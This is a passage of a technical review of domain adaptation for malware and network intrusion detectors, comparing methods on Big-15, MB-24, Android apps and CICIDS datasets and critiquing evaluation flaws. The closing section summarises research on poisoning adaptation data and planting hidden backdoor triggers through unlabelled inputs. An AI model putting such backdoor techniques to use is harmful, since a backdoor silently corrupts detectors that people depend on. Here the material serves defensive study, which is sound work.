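Big-15, a benchmark that Microsoft released in 2015, has 10,868 labelled malware samples from nine families. Li and colleagues removed one family from the source and made it the target, and did this with each of the three largest families in turn. They added benign programs from clean installations of Windows 8, 10 and 11 with common applications, and split them at random between source and target. They drew between 20 and 500 labelled samples at random from the target's training half and tested on the other half.

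Malware made up about a quarter of the target data, so 20 randomly chosen labeled samples included only about five from the new family. With those 20 labels, the adversarial method averaged more than 98% accuracy. The better of two fine-tuned graph classifiers, MCBG, reached 91%. A detector that labeled everything benign would have been about 74% accurate.

These scores probably overstate how well the methods handle new malware, because Big-15's families are very similar. Li and colleagues measured this with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each sample's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and Big-15's family labels scored −0.112. A negative value means that samples tend to be closer to another family than to their own, so the remaining families still contain most of what a held-out family does.

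They therefore regrouped the malware. A graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph and rebuilds it, represented each program as 256 numbers. They then combined the groupings from three clustering algorithms with the original family labels, weighting each grouping by how well it separated the samples. This produced four clusters, three of which they used in turn as the unseen family.

The regrouping made the test only slightly harder. The silhouette coefficient rose only to −0.036, so the new clusters still overlap. One reason may be that Li and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each program. The same output position can mean different things in separately trained networks, so distances between programs are hard to interpret.

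The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the three held-out groups. The network is similar in every row. DAN matches features using a distance formula instead of a discriminator.

| Method | Original families, 20 labels | Regrouped, 20 labels | Regrouped, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only (MCBG) | 79.7 | 78.4 | 99.4 |
| Fine-tuning (MCBG) | 91.9 | 87.7 | 99.3 |
| DAN | 96.1 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
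| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 96.6 | 99.5 |

Regrouping lowered the fine-tuned classifier's score by 4.2 points with 20 labels. Its largest loss in accuracy was 5.8 points, with 50 labels, while the adversarial method lost an average of 0.5 points of accuracy across all label budgets. With 500 labels, the methods perform equally well, and a model trained only on the new labels does as well as any model that uses old malware.

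On the regrouped data, DAN provides about seven of the nine points gained over fine-tuning, so most of the gain does not come from the discriminator. Some of it may not come from alignment either, because DAN and the adversarial method keep training on the old samples, while fine-tuning drops them. The comparison lacks a control that trains jointly on both sets of labels with the adversarial weight at zero.

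Li and colleagues also tried the method on other descriptions of the same programs. With 965 hand-chosen features, such as how often a program uses each instruction, an adversarial network with the same layers as the ordinary one reached 94.1% accuracy with 20 labels, against 91.0% for fine-tuning, but the lead disappeared by 500 labels. With images of the files, which MD-ADA also uses, it reached 88.6% against 86.2%. The graph version scored 96.6%, so the choice of input mattered at least as much as the choice of training method.

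### Malware from 2024

Big-15 has no dates, so it cannot show how a detector performs as malware really changes over time. Li and colleagues collected a new dataset, MB-24, from the daily feed of MalwareBazaar, a public malware exchange. It holds between 1,080 and 1,618 Windows samples from 81 to 126 families for each month from March to September 2024, with June left out to give the malware time to drift. The samples from March to May are the source. One test uses target labels from July and test samples from August, and the other uses target labels from August and test samples from September.

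The table shows average F1 in per cent.

| Method | 20 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only (MCBG) | 53.8 | 62.7 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning (MCBG) | 68.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| DAN | 70.5 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| Adversarial training | 72.1 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

All the scores are far below those on Big-15. Adversarial training still scores highest, but only about 1 to 2 points above DAN and 4 to 5 above fine-tuning.

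To find out how high these scores could go, Li and colleagues trained two ordinary classifiers on 75% of a month's samples and tested them on the rest. The classifiers reached 77% and 79% accuracy. The adversarial method matched them with 200 labels a month, while fine-tuning needed 500. Since 75% of a month's samples included 1,209 malware samples in August and 1,002 in September, they conclude that their method cuts labelling by a factor of five.

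The 2.5-fold saving in labels compared with fine-tuning is the more useful figure. The two classifiers were not a true ceiling, because they trained on a single month and never saw the malware from March to May. The adversarial method outperformed them once it had 500 labels. An accuracy of 77% to 79% is also a modest target, since calling every test program benign would score 56%, and it would not satisfy a security team however few labels it took.

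Li and colleagues also tested the methods on September samples encrypted with Hyperion, a tool that encrypts a program and restores it only when it runs. Every method lost accuracy, although the adversarial one lost the least. Adding 20 encrypted August samples to 100 ordinary ones raised the adversarial method's accuracy on the encrypted September malware by 11%. This suggests that a team could improve detection without labelling more malware, by encrypting samples it has already labelled.

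This is the study's only test of deliberate evasion. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), neither this method nor other detectors that keep learning from new samples account for attackers who craft files to fool the model.

### Telling families apart

A detector may also have to identify the malware's family, so that analysts know what an infection is likely to do. For this task, Li and colleagues used MalwareDrift, which splits the history of each of seven families at the point where its characteristics changed sharply. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained on the older part lose 23 to 39 points of accuracy on the newer part.

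The source and target domains contain the same seven families plus benign programs, so every target class has a real counterpart in the source. With ten labelled samples per class, adversarial training reached 83% accuracy, compared with 74% for DAN and 71% and 69% for the two fine-tuned classifiers. With 45 samples per class, its lead over the better fine-tuned classifier shrank from 12 points to 2. The 9-point lead over DAN is the discriminator's largest advantage in the study, and it occurs in the experiment that best fits the assumptions of domain adaptation.

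To detect entirely new families, Li and colleagues fitted a one-class support vector machine to the adapted features, much as DI-NIDS does for network traffic. This classifier labels a program "unknown" if its features fall outside the region of the known classes. The team tested it on families from Big-15.

| New families | Share flagged as unknown | Share mistaken for benign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% | 1.05% |
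| 5 | 84.0% | 4.04% |
| 9 | 83.3% | 4.46% |

The detector classified few new samples as harmless. But these two measures do not show how often it rejects programs from known families, so a detector that labelled everything unknown would score perfectly on both. The new families also came from a different collection, which may have made them easier to recognise as unknown.

### Updating without any labels

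*LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) removes the analysts from the monthly cycle by training on old labelled malware and the newest month's unlabelled programs. The resulting detector then classifies the following month's programs, which were not used in training, whereas Hashemi and colleagues scored PPPL on the traffic it had adapted to.

They start from the information loss that Johansson and colleagues analysed. Without target labels, nothing in plain adversarial training stops the extractor from discarding the information that separates malware from benign programs in the target domain.

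#### Shared and domain-specific features

Li and Bertino therefore use MaxDIRep, a method from image recognition that splits the features into a shared part and a domain-specific part. A decoder has to rebuild the input from both parts, so together they must keep the information needed to do so. Two further losses determine how that information is divided between them. The adversarial loss acts on the shared part, and a penalty discourages the network from storing information in the domain-specific part.

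The penalty measures how far each domain-specific number is from plain random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. For a number with mean m and variance v, it is

½ (m² + v − 1 − log v).

A number that is pure noise carries no information about the program and adds no penalty. One that the network sets precisely, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1, adds a penalty of 2.70. The network therefore incurs a smaller penalty by putting information in the shared part, unless that information would reveal the domain. The sizes of the two parts also favor the shared part, which has 9,216 numbers for each program, compared with 288 in the domain-specific part.

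This prevents the neural network from discarding information, but it does not ensure that malware aligns with malware. In the crossed-clusters example, a feature for short and long flows matched each network's attacks with the other's benign traffic. A flow's length and its network together identify which of the four kinds of flow it is. Under the correct matching, the shared feature is "attack" or "benign", and this feature and the network also identify the kind of flow. In both cases the domain-specific part has to store only the network, so the added losses do not favour the correct matching.

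The decoder also restricts the input. Rebuilding a control-flow graph takes memory that grows with the square of the number of blocks, so Li and Bertino instead run this step on images of the files, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels.

The split gives a small gain. On the regrouped Big-15, with no target labels, the split version reached 93.1% accuracy and an F1 of 91.1%, compared with 90.0% and 87.2% for plain adversarial training on the same images. On control-flow graphs, the plain version had an F1 of 90.9%, almost the same as the split version's.

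#### Filtering the pseudo-labels

The trained model then assigns pseudo-labels to the new programs. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the method keeps a pseudo-label only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.95 and the program is not an outlier among those with the same pseudo-label.

The second test is meant to catch confident mistakes. If the model is 97% sure that a malicious program is benign, the program's shared features may still look odd next to those of other programs labelled benign. Li and Bertino tried five ways of finding such outliers and preferred the local outlier factor, which compares how closely packed the samples are around a program with how closely packed they are around its neighbours. A program in a much sparser area than its neighbours counts as an outlier, and the method discards the most extreme 20% of each class.

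The table shows the effect on three datasets. MB-24+ extends MB-24 to December 2024. The share kept for MalwareDrift is derived from the combined score that Li and Bertino report.

| Dataset | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MB-24+ | 79.8% | 88.2% | 61% |
| Big-15, regrouped | 92.1% | 97.9% | 69% |
| MalwareDrift | about 49% | 77% | about 36% |

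The outlier test is local, so it misses a new family that lands among the benign programs as a tight cluster. Each member has close neighbours, so none looks like an outlier. The filter works best against scattered errors, but a new family is likely to produce errors in a group.

The last step trains a new detector on control-flow graphs, using Li and colleagues' adversarial method with pseudo-labels in place of an analyst's labels. Each month's update starts again from the old labelled data, so mistakes in one month's pseudo-labels do not carry over into the next month's.

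#### How close it comes to full labelling

Li and Bertino ran five monthly updates on MB-24+, from July to November, and tested each on the following month. Between 27% and 50% of each month's families had not appeared the month before. Average accuracy was 82% and average macro-F1 was 79%.

They compared these scores with two models that received no update and two that received true labels for every new program. Each pair had one image-based and one graph-based model. The method was 7.6 and 12.6 points more accurate than the models without an update, and 2.8 and 4 points less accurate than the fully labelled ones. Its macro-F1 was 9.1 to 11.1 points higher than that of the models without an update and 2 to 3.4 points lower than that of the fully labelled ones.

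Part of the gain over the models without an update comes from how weak those models were. Their accuracy works out at about 74% and 69%. About 77% of the programs in the image tests were benign, so whichever of the two models read images was less accurate than a detector that labels every program benign. The macro-F1 gains are the fairer measure. The 82% is also the best result from four set-ups, and Li and Bertino needed the true labels to identify it.

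Li and Bertino note that 82% is about what the method of Li and colleagues achieved with 300 labelled samples. The comparison is rough because the earlier test had only two updates and a larger share of malware. They make a similar comparison on the regrouped Big-15, where the 98% accuracy equals that of the labelled method with 50 samples.

The method failed on MalwareDrift, reaching 52.9% accuracy on the eight classes, compared with 83% for the method that used ten labelled samples per class. Those 80 labels helped far more than 1,189 unlabelled programs. Filtering could not make up for poor initial predictions, and the classes that the first step predicted badly also had the worst pseudo-labels afterwards.

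Li and Bertino blame the small size of some classes, and advise using the method only where each target class has at least 244 samples. The evidence for this threshold is thin. They found it by ranking the eight classes of MalwareDrift by size and comparing the largest quarter with the rest. By their counts, only two classes have that many samples, and one of those is the benign class. They say the threshold is not a definitive cutoff.

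The advice is easy to follow when the only classes are malware and benign, because a month's feed contains more than a thousand malware samples. But it rules out nearly every case where the classifier must name the family, because a month of MB-24+ has between 11 and 15 samples per family on average, and a family that has just appeared will rarely have more.

### Replacing the discriminator

Two systems from 2026 adapt malware detectors without a discriminator, and one of them includes the adversarial method as a baseline.

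#### A test on ten years of Android apps

Chen and colleagues built HYDRA for Android. It represents an app with a control-flow graph for each function and a call graph showing which functions call which. It replaces the adversarial loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls programs of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, whether the programs are old or new. For each program, the loss is the negative logarithm of the share of its total similarity that comes from programs of its own class. The loss is 0.22 when that share is 0.8 and 1.61 when it is 0.2.

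New programs without labels receive pseudo-labels, but these affect only the contrastive loss. The classifier trains only on true labels, so wrong pseudo-labels do not affect it directly.

To test this, Chen and colleagues used about 500,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious. They trained one detector on apps from 2012 and tested it on those from 2013 to 2015, and trained another on apps from 2016 and tested it on those from 2017 to 2022. Each detector received a fixed number of labels a month. The baselines included a version of Li and colleagues' method, listed as ADDA, although that name belongs to Tzeng and colleagues' method. The table shows the results with 50 labels a month, in per cent. HCC is an earlier contrastive method that chooses which apps analysts should label.

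| Method | Malware missed, 2013–2015 | False alarms, 2013–2015 | Malware missed, 2017–2022 | False alarms, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, fine-tuned | 65.0 | 1.2 | 34.7 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial training | 60.1 | 0.6 | 54.4 | 2.3 |
| HCC | 40.5 | 1.0 | 38.2 | 2.4 |
| HYDRA without graphs | 48.0 | 1.6 | 34.4 | 1.9 |
| HYDRA | 38.7 | 0.8 | 32.8 | 0.6 |

The adversarial detector missed more than half of the malware in both periods. From 2017 on, it missed far more malware than a simple fine-tuned network that used only a list of the app's permissions, function names and similar features, but it raised fewer false alarms. More labels helped, but with 400 a month the adversarial detector still missed 51% of the malware in the first period and 39% in the second.

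HYDRA's lead over HCC is much smaller than the published F1 scores suggest, which are 94.8 for HYDRA and 71.3 for HCC on 2013 to 2015. The two scores cannot be the same metric, because the methods have similar rates of missed malware and false alarms. With a tenth of the apps malicious, the rates in the table imply a malware-class F1 of about 73 for HYDRA and 71 for HCC. HYDRA's published score is consistent with an F1 averaged over both classes and weighted by class size, which the benign apps dominate. Converting the rates for adversarial training in the same way gives about 55, compared with a published 91.8.

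The result is evidence against adversarial alignment under real drift, but the experiment does not exactly replicate the Windows study. Chen and colleagues described each block of code by 11 simple counts, such as the number of calls, instead of PalmTree's features. The adversarial method also ran out of memory after February 2021, so its average for the second period covers fewer months.

The gap was much smaller when they held out whole families, as Li and colleagues had done. With 50 labels on the five largest families in their collection, adversarial training had an F1 of 93.1% and HYDRA 93.8%, both well above fine-tuning at 89%. On Drebin, an older Android collection, a fine-tuned network beat adversarial training at four of the five label budgets. Adapting to a held-out family is evidently easier than adapting to several years of real change, and success at the first is weak evidence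 of success at the second.

#### Giving a new family its own place

Alignment assumes that new malware resembles older malware. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) drops that assumption when naming families. It trains a network to place samples of the same family close together, then draws a boundary around each family's clusters. A program outside every boundary goes into a buffer. Once ten programs in the buffer form a dense group, their average becomes the prototype of a new family, and later programs near it are assigned to that family.

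The network was trained on eight Windows malware families and tested on eight others. It flagged 84% of the new families' samples as unfamiliar. With prototypes built from as few as ten samples, it classified the new families with an average F1 of 0.85, which rose to 0.94 after retraining on at least 100 samples of each.

Guldemir and colleagues did not test adversarial training, so their results don't show which of the two approaches works better. Their network flagged only 20% of the samples from one new family, Vobfus, as unfamiliar. Vobfus often installs other malware, including two families in the network's training data, and the network placed its samples near theirs. When they retrained the network without those two families, the Vobfus samples formed their own cluster.

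Alignment is meant to make a new family's features overlap with those of old malware, so that a detector that only separates malware from benign programs correctly classifies the new family as malware. The same overlap is an error when the task is to name the family.

### Why malware may suit alignment better than traffic

Across these studies, adversarial training improved on fine-tuning for Windows malware more consistently than it improved on simple baselines for network traffic, where CDAN made detectors worse in five of six transfers. One possible reason is that a program contains the instructions for what it does. Chen and colleagues give the example of CryptoLocker, a ransomware family whose versions differ greatly in their code but all have to search for files, encrypt them and notify the victim. A flow record describes an attack only through packet counts and timings, which also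 depend on the server and the network. Alignment can only match what the two domains share, and two versions of a malicious program may have more in common than two recordings of an attack do.

Some of the evidence fits this hypothesis. When Chen and colleagues reduced HYDRA to one level of description, the call graph alone gave an F1 of 92.7% on held-out Drebin families, and the graphs inside each function gave 84.1%. A program's overall workflow thus seems to carry over to new families better than the details of its code. Guldemir and colleagues tested newer samples of the eight families their network was trained on. Without adaptation, the network classified 68% of them as known families and labeled 94% of those correctly. Results varied widely by family, with every sample labeled correctly for two families but only about half for Simda and Upatre.

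Other evidence suggests a less favorable explanation. The Windows experiments with a discriminator randomly split one collection of benign programs between the source and target. Only the malware differed, so these experiments had the same advantage as the network tests that stay within one testbed.

Benign software also changes as vendors release new versions and products. Li and Bertino assume that it stays fairly stable, since their benign files have no dates. The Android apps in the HYDRA study are dated, so the benign apps could drift along with the malicious ones, and adversarial training did worst on these apps. Benign drift could explain that result, but so could the change of platform or the simpler code features. Dated benign Windows programs would help separate these explanations, because researchers could introduce benign drift while keeping the method, features and malware the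 same.

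## How adaptation compares with simpler methods, and how tests mislead

Operators can often use simpler methods than adversarial training, such as fine-tuning the old detector, choosing more carefully which flows an analyst labels, or letting the detector label the new traffic itself. Three recent studies measured how well these methods work on network traffic. None included a domain-adversarial detector, so their results provide baselines for adversarial training but don't show whether it performs better.

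### Small detectors on industrial networks

Hakim and colleagues studied detectors of 5 to 8 kilobytes, small enough for cheap industrial hardware. They trained four kinds on Edge-IIoTset: a decision tree, a plain neural network, a convolutional network, and an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the features one at a time). They tested the detectors without retraining on Gotham 2025, a recording of 104 connected devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed.

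The three datasets share no raw fields, so Hakim and colleagues described every record by 16 yes-or-no features: four TCP flags (markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection), four protocol categories, and four categories each for the source and destination port. The table gives the F1 score for the attack class. The last row is the score for flagging every record as an attack, calculated from the attack share implied by the published accuracy, precision and recall.

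| Model | Edge-IIoTset (own network) | Gotham, natural rate | WUSTL, natural rate | Gotham, "balanced" | WUSTL, "balanced" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.530 |
| Plain network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 | 0.263 | 0.429 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.424 |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 | 0.284 | 0.391 |
| (flag everything) | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

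On WUSTL, every model scored below a detector that flags everything, some only slightly. At the natural attack rate of 7.3%, the models caught 67% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 98% to 99% of benign flows, so a benign flow was at least as likely to raise an alarm as an attack. Missing data may be part of the reason, because WUSTL does not record TCP flags and Hakim and colleagues filled those four features with zeros. They acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from other differences between the networks.

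They also report that the sampling method can change which network looks harder. Every model scored higher on WUSTL than on Gotham in the "balanced" samples, but lower at natural attack rates. The bottom row reverses in the same way, so the share of attacks is enough to explain the change. Judging from the published scores, attacks made up about 10% of the "balanced" Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL one, so neither was really balanced.

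#### Do the models rely on port numbers?

A port number identifies the service a connection is for, such as 443 for encrypted web pages. An attack tool in a testbed usually targets the same port every time, so a model can learn to recognize the port instead of the attack. Hakim and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing each port number with one of four categories: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and 49152 or above.

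Replacing exact port numbers with categories removed one shortcut. With exact numbers, the decision tree and the LSTM had clearly beaten the other two models on Edge-IIoTset, and with categories all four scored the same. But the models then relied on the categories. According to SHAP, the five most influential features were all port categories, which together accounted for 83% of the total influence in the decision tree and 73% in the plain network. The tree's most influential feature, "no destination port", applies to 40.5% of attack records in the training data, Edge-IIoTset, but 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

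Hakim and colleagues did not report transfer scores with the port features removed altogether, so it is unknown how much this shortcut lowers F1. Removing them would leave eight features, four of which are blank in WUSTL.

#### Recovery with a few labels

They then split the Gotham sample in half, used one half (about 59,000 records) as a pool of labels, and tested on the other. They trained the three neural networks for five more passes on the new labels only, and retrained the tree from scratch on the old and new data together.

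The results differ sharply by model. The LSTM's F1 rose to 0.585 with 2,961 labels but fell back to 0.429 with 14,805. The tree did not improve until it had 14,805 labels, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The plain network's F1 barely rose, from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network never improved.

The tree's late recovery probably has more to do with how it was trained than with trees in general. Its training set contained about 210,000 old records, so the 2,961 new ones made up 1.4% of it, and the tree could treat them as exceptions. Hakim and colleagues did not train any model on the Gotham labels alone, so it is unclear whether the old data helped. About 10% of the Gotham sample were attacks, so even 2,961 labels would include roughly 300 confirmed examples, far more than an analyst would have for a new attack.

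### Choosing which flows to label

NetGuard, a system by Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, starts from the view that labels are expensive and should go where they help most. It fits one mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the labelled source data and another to the unlabelled target data. Each target flow x then gets the score

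score(x) = log p_target(x) − log p_source(x),

where the two densities come from the two mixtures. A flow that is twenty times as common in the new data as in the old scores 3.0, and one that is equally common in both scores 0. An analyst labels the flows with the highest scores.

This score is the raw output of an ideal adversarial-training discriminator with the sign reversed. For such a flow, that discriminator would give a source probability of 1/21, or about 5%. Adversarial training uses this information to change the features until the difference between source and target disappears, while NetGuard uses it to decide which flows an analyst should look at.

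The second half of the system handles rare attacks. A generative model trained on the labelled examples of a rare class produces synthetic ones, and a simple classifier discards those that look benign. The detector, a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, then retrains on the combined data.

Gupta and colleagues tested NetGuard in both directions between CICIDS2017 and CIC-2018, sampling about 100,000 flows from each. The rival methods choose flows that the model is unsure about (uncertainty), choose flows that cover the data evenly (Coreset), or combine the two criteria (CLUE). All of them label 1% of the data. The table gives percentages.

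| Method | 2017 to 2018, F1 | 2017 to 2018, accuracy | 2018 to 2017, F1 | 2018 to 2017, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.62 | 60.62 | 58.28 | 58.28 |
| Coreset | 63.34 | 68.00 | 87.28 | 89.35 |
| Uncertainty | 74.18 | 79.13 | 84.41 | 84.55 |
| CLUE | 79.71 | 83.39 | 95.98 | 96.01 |
| NetGuard, selection only | 81.78 | 85.81 | 96.19 | 96.10 |
| NetGuard, with synthetic attacks | 86.00 | 88.00 | 98.01 | 99.00 |
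| Retrained on the target's training labels | 93.22 | 93.22 | 98.95 | 98.95 |

Most of the gain comes from having about 800 labels and choosing them well. Synthetic attacks add 4 points in one direction and 2 in the other. The choice of labels matters because an unreliable model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which flows to label. Uncertainty sampling took 578 of its 799 flows from one denial-of-service tool, GoldenEye, and none from three other attack types. NetGuard's selection included at least 15 flows of every type.

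In the first and last rows of the table, F1 equals accuracy to the last digit, which suggests that those rows use a different kind of average from the others. Gupta and colleagues also publish scores for each class in the 2017 to 2018 test. Weighting these by class size gives an F1 of about 0.33 without adaptation, 0.84 for NetGuard and 0.75 for full retraining, against published figures of 0.61, 0.86 and 0.93. The 0.75 includes a zero for botnet traffic, which is probably a misprint, but even a perfect score there would raise the average only to 0.84. Accuracy is therefore the safer comparison. By accuracy, NetGuard closes about 84% of the gap between no adaptation and full retraining in one direction and all of it in the other.

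Some attacks stay hard to detect however many labels are available. Synthetic examples raised the F1 score for infiltration, in which an attacker works from inside the network, from 0.23 to 0.28, and full retraining reached only 0.34. Flow records may contain too little evidence of infiltration for any adaptation method to detect it.

Gupta and colleagues also departed from their stated rule for choosing which classes to enlarge with synthetic examples. The rule selects classes below 5% of the training data, but in the 2017 to 2018 test they enlarged four classes that still scored badly after the labelling step. Two of these, FTP password guessing and the denial-of-service tool Slowhttptest, made up 7.9% and 5.5% of the 2017 sample, and they did not enlarge botnet traffic, which made up 2%. An operator would need many labelled target flows to make the same choice, so part of the last 4 points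 may depend on information that the 1% labelling budget would not provide.

One test trained classifiers on July traffic and evaluated them on August traffic from UGR'16, a dataset of real traffic from a Spanish internet provider. The neural network's F1 rose from 68.77% to 70.57% with NetGuard's selection, and to 89.66% when synthetic attacks were added. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 94.04% with CLUE's selection and no synthetic data. Changing the classifier therefore raised F1 more than NetGuard's whole procedure did for the neural network. This is a reason to include tree-based models among the baselines for any adaptation method on flow records.

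### Detecting a shift and relabelling automatically

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* presents a method that works without an analyst. Its detector is an autoencoder trained to place normal flows close together and attacks far from them. It computes the probability that a flow is normal from the flow's similarity to the average normal flow.

The system uses a permutation test to compare the histogram of these probabilities for new traffic with the one for old traffic. The test shuffles flows between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the original ones. If the difference is significant, the system picks a small set of old and new flows that together reproduce the new histogram, and fine-tunes a copy of the detector on them with its own pseudo-labels. An extra loss penalises the copy for changing how similar pairs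 of flows are to each other, which helps it retain what it learned earlier. The histogram test suits changes in ordinary traffic, but a new attack that makes up a few flows in a thousand would barely change the histogram.

The researchers report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's, an earlier system that needs clean normal data and manual labels, and up to 7.42% higher than those of another continually updated detector. One of their two tests is well designed because three of its four test years come after the adaptation. It uses a ten-year set of traffic from Kyoto University, and the detector is trained on data from 2007, adapted on data from 2011, and tested on data from 2011 to 2014.

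The other test, from CICIDS2017 to CICDDoS2019, is much weaker. The 2019 data was 99.35% attacks, so the researchers added synthetic normal flows, mostly by interpolating between neighbouring real ones. Synthetic normal flows outnumber real ones by about 50 to 1. The researchers appear to have added them before splitting the data into 80% for adaptation and 20% for testing. If so, many test flows lie between flows the system had already adapted to.

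They also kept IP addresses, flow identifiers and timestamps as features. In a testbed, a few machines carry out all the attacks at scheduled times, so these fields can nearly determine the label. A detector that correctly labels some flows from one address can apply the same label to the rest without learning anything about the attack.

### What to look for in an adaptation experiment

These studies and the earlier ones share a handful of faults, and a reader can check for each of them.

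A paper that reports transfer in only one direction may credit the method for a result that is due to an easy task. In the NetGuard results, uncertainty sampling beats Coreset by 11 points from 2017 to 2018, but Coreset is 3 points better in reverse. NetGuard's lead over CLUE, before it adds synthetic attacks, is 2.1 points in one direction and 0.2 in the other.

If an adapted model is compared only with the source-only model, any improvement from the target labels is wrongly attributed to the adversarial loss. A fair test also includes the old model fine-tuned on the same labels and a new model trained on those labels alone. The most informative baseline is the adaptation network with the adversarial weight set to zero, because it differs from the full method only in that weight. *PINSIGHT* (Kortz, Paar and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a Wi-Fi sensing model, where adversarial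 training did no better than the same model with no domain objective.

If researchers use target scores to choose the adversarial weight, the number of training passes or the classes to enlarge, they report results for a detector that no operator could have built without target labels. Random variation between training runs inflates these results further. The convolutional network of Hakim and colleagues had an average F1 of 0.277 on Gotham, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across five training runs that differed only in their random seed. Picking the best of ten such runs by test score would give an F1 of about 0.44 on average, with no real improvement in the detector. Papers should therefore report which data was used to choose each setting and how much scores vary over several seeds.

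A test set with too many attacks makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. NetGuard's 2018 sample was 76% attacks, and its published false positive rate was 24.5%. If that is the share of benign flows that raise an alarm, a network with 200 attacks among 10,000 flows would produce about 2,400 false alarms. DI-NIDS doesn't make clear which class its F1 score refers to. Papers should state this or publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

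The attack rate matters less when a detector raises few false alarms. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, emulated a small company network and trained a classifier on a recording with 9.2% attack flows. Its F1 over five classes was 0.88 on that recording and 0.82 on a second, where the same attacks happened at a more natural pace and made up 1.5% of flows. A third recording had a similar attack rate, 1.1%, but failed name lookups by the users' browsers made up about 90% of all flows, and F1 fell to 0.27. A test should therefore also vary the ordinary traffic, because a change in harmless background traffic can lower F1 far more than a change in the attack rate.

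Researchers should at least remove addresses, ports and timestamps from the data, because these fields can reveal the label within a testbed. They also let the discriminator tell two networks apart by address range alone, so the extractor learns mainly to hide addresses. The port experiment showed that a model can use a coarse version of a field in much the same way, so researchers should also check which features the trained model relies on and how common those features are in the target's attacks.

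The final test should use target data that training has not touched, from a later period or a separate attack campaign. A score on the same flows that a method adapted to, like PPPL's, does not show how the method handles later traffic. NetGuard removes the flows that the analyst labelled from its test set, but it fits its target mixture to the whole pool, including the flows it is later tested on. The held-out attacks should also differ from the known ones, which is why the malware families in Big-15 were regrouped.

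### When attackers can influence the training data

In security, attackers can poison domain adaptation, meaning they corrupt the data on which the model trains, by sending traffic to the network that supplies the unlabelled data or uploading files to the malware feed. This risk is largely absent when the target is a set of photographs. According to *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), poisoning the original training set often takes insider access, whereas newly arriving data gives outsiders a natural point of access.

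The word "adversarial" in the method's name refers to the discriminator, not to evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input to escape a trained detector. A model that transfers well can still be vulnerable to these attacks. When Hakim and colleagues tested their four models against evasion, the two that had transferred best to Gotham lost 88 points of accuracy, and the other two lost about 45.

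Attackers already have some influence over an aligned detector through label shift, because they control how common attacks are while it adapts.

#### What the experiments found

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, gave the theoretical reason for concern. They proved that

target error ≥ M − source error − D,

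where D is the distance between the two feature distributions and M is how much the correct labels for the same features differ between the domains. Training drives the source error and D towards zero, so the target error ends up close to M, which training cannot see. With the crossed clusters of the short and long flows, M is 1 and every target verdict is wrong. Mehra and colleagues also construct a case with two equally good solutions, one right and one wrong, in which a little misinformation is enough to tip training towards the wrong one.

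They then tested this on images by adding poisoned samples, equal to 10% of the size of the target set, to the labelled source data. The table shows the target accuracy (%) of the standard domain-adversarial network on four digit tasks.

| Transfer | Clean data | With mislabelled source images | With mislabelled target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits (MNIST) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 1.5 |
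| MNIST to digits on photographs | 76.2 | 70.0 | 0.5 |
| MNIST to USPS | 92.2 | 93.4 | 1.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 92.7 | 92.1 | 5.8 |

Mislabelled source images did little harm, because correct labels for similar images outnumbered them. Mislabelled target images pushed accuracy far below the 10% that guessing would achieve, because they were the only labelled examples that looked like the target, and the alignment pulled each target class towards the wrong source class. CDAN failed in the same way. On Office-31, where the networks started from ImageNet features, accuracy fell less, but still usually by more than 20 points, and the reweighted methods designed for label shift also lost accuracy.

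An outsider could rarely insert labelled records into a company's source data, so this attack is less realistic for a private dataset than for a public or shared one. However, pseudo-labelling can produce similar records without a break-in, because training treats a target flow with a wrong pseudo-label as a labelled sample. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses pseudo-labels to update malware detectors, lists as a limitation that crafted samples in the unlabelled pool can make the process reinforce its own mistakes. It describes defending against such a targeted attack as still an open problem.

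Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, poisoned the unlabelled target data used to adapt a trained source model. The aim was to plant a backdoor, which makes the adapted model output a class the attacker chose whenever a hidden pattern appears in the input. In one set of image experiments, the backdoor worked 78% of the time, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 87.0% to 86.1%. Testing an adapted detector on ordinary labelled flows would therefore not reveal such a backdoor.

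Other work suggests that some of the concern is exaggerated. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, studied models that keep updating on the data they are classifying. Earlier attacks on such models assumed the attacker had extensive knowledge, such as full access to the model or to other users' data. Under more realistic assumptions, the adaptation methods were more robust than researchers had believed. Image experiments also do not carry over directly to traffic, where an attacker can change packet sizes and timing only in ways that keep the attack working.

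#### Defences

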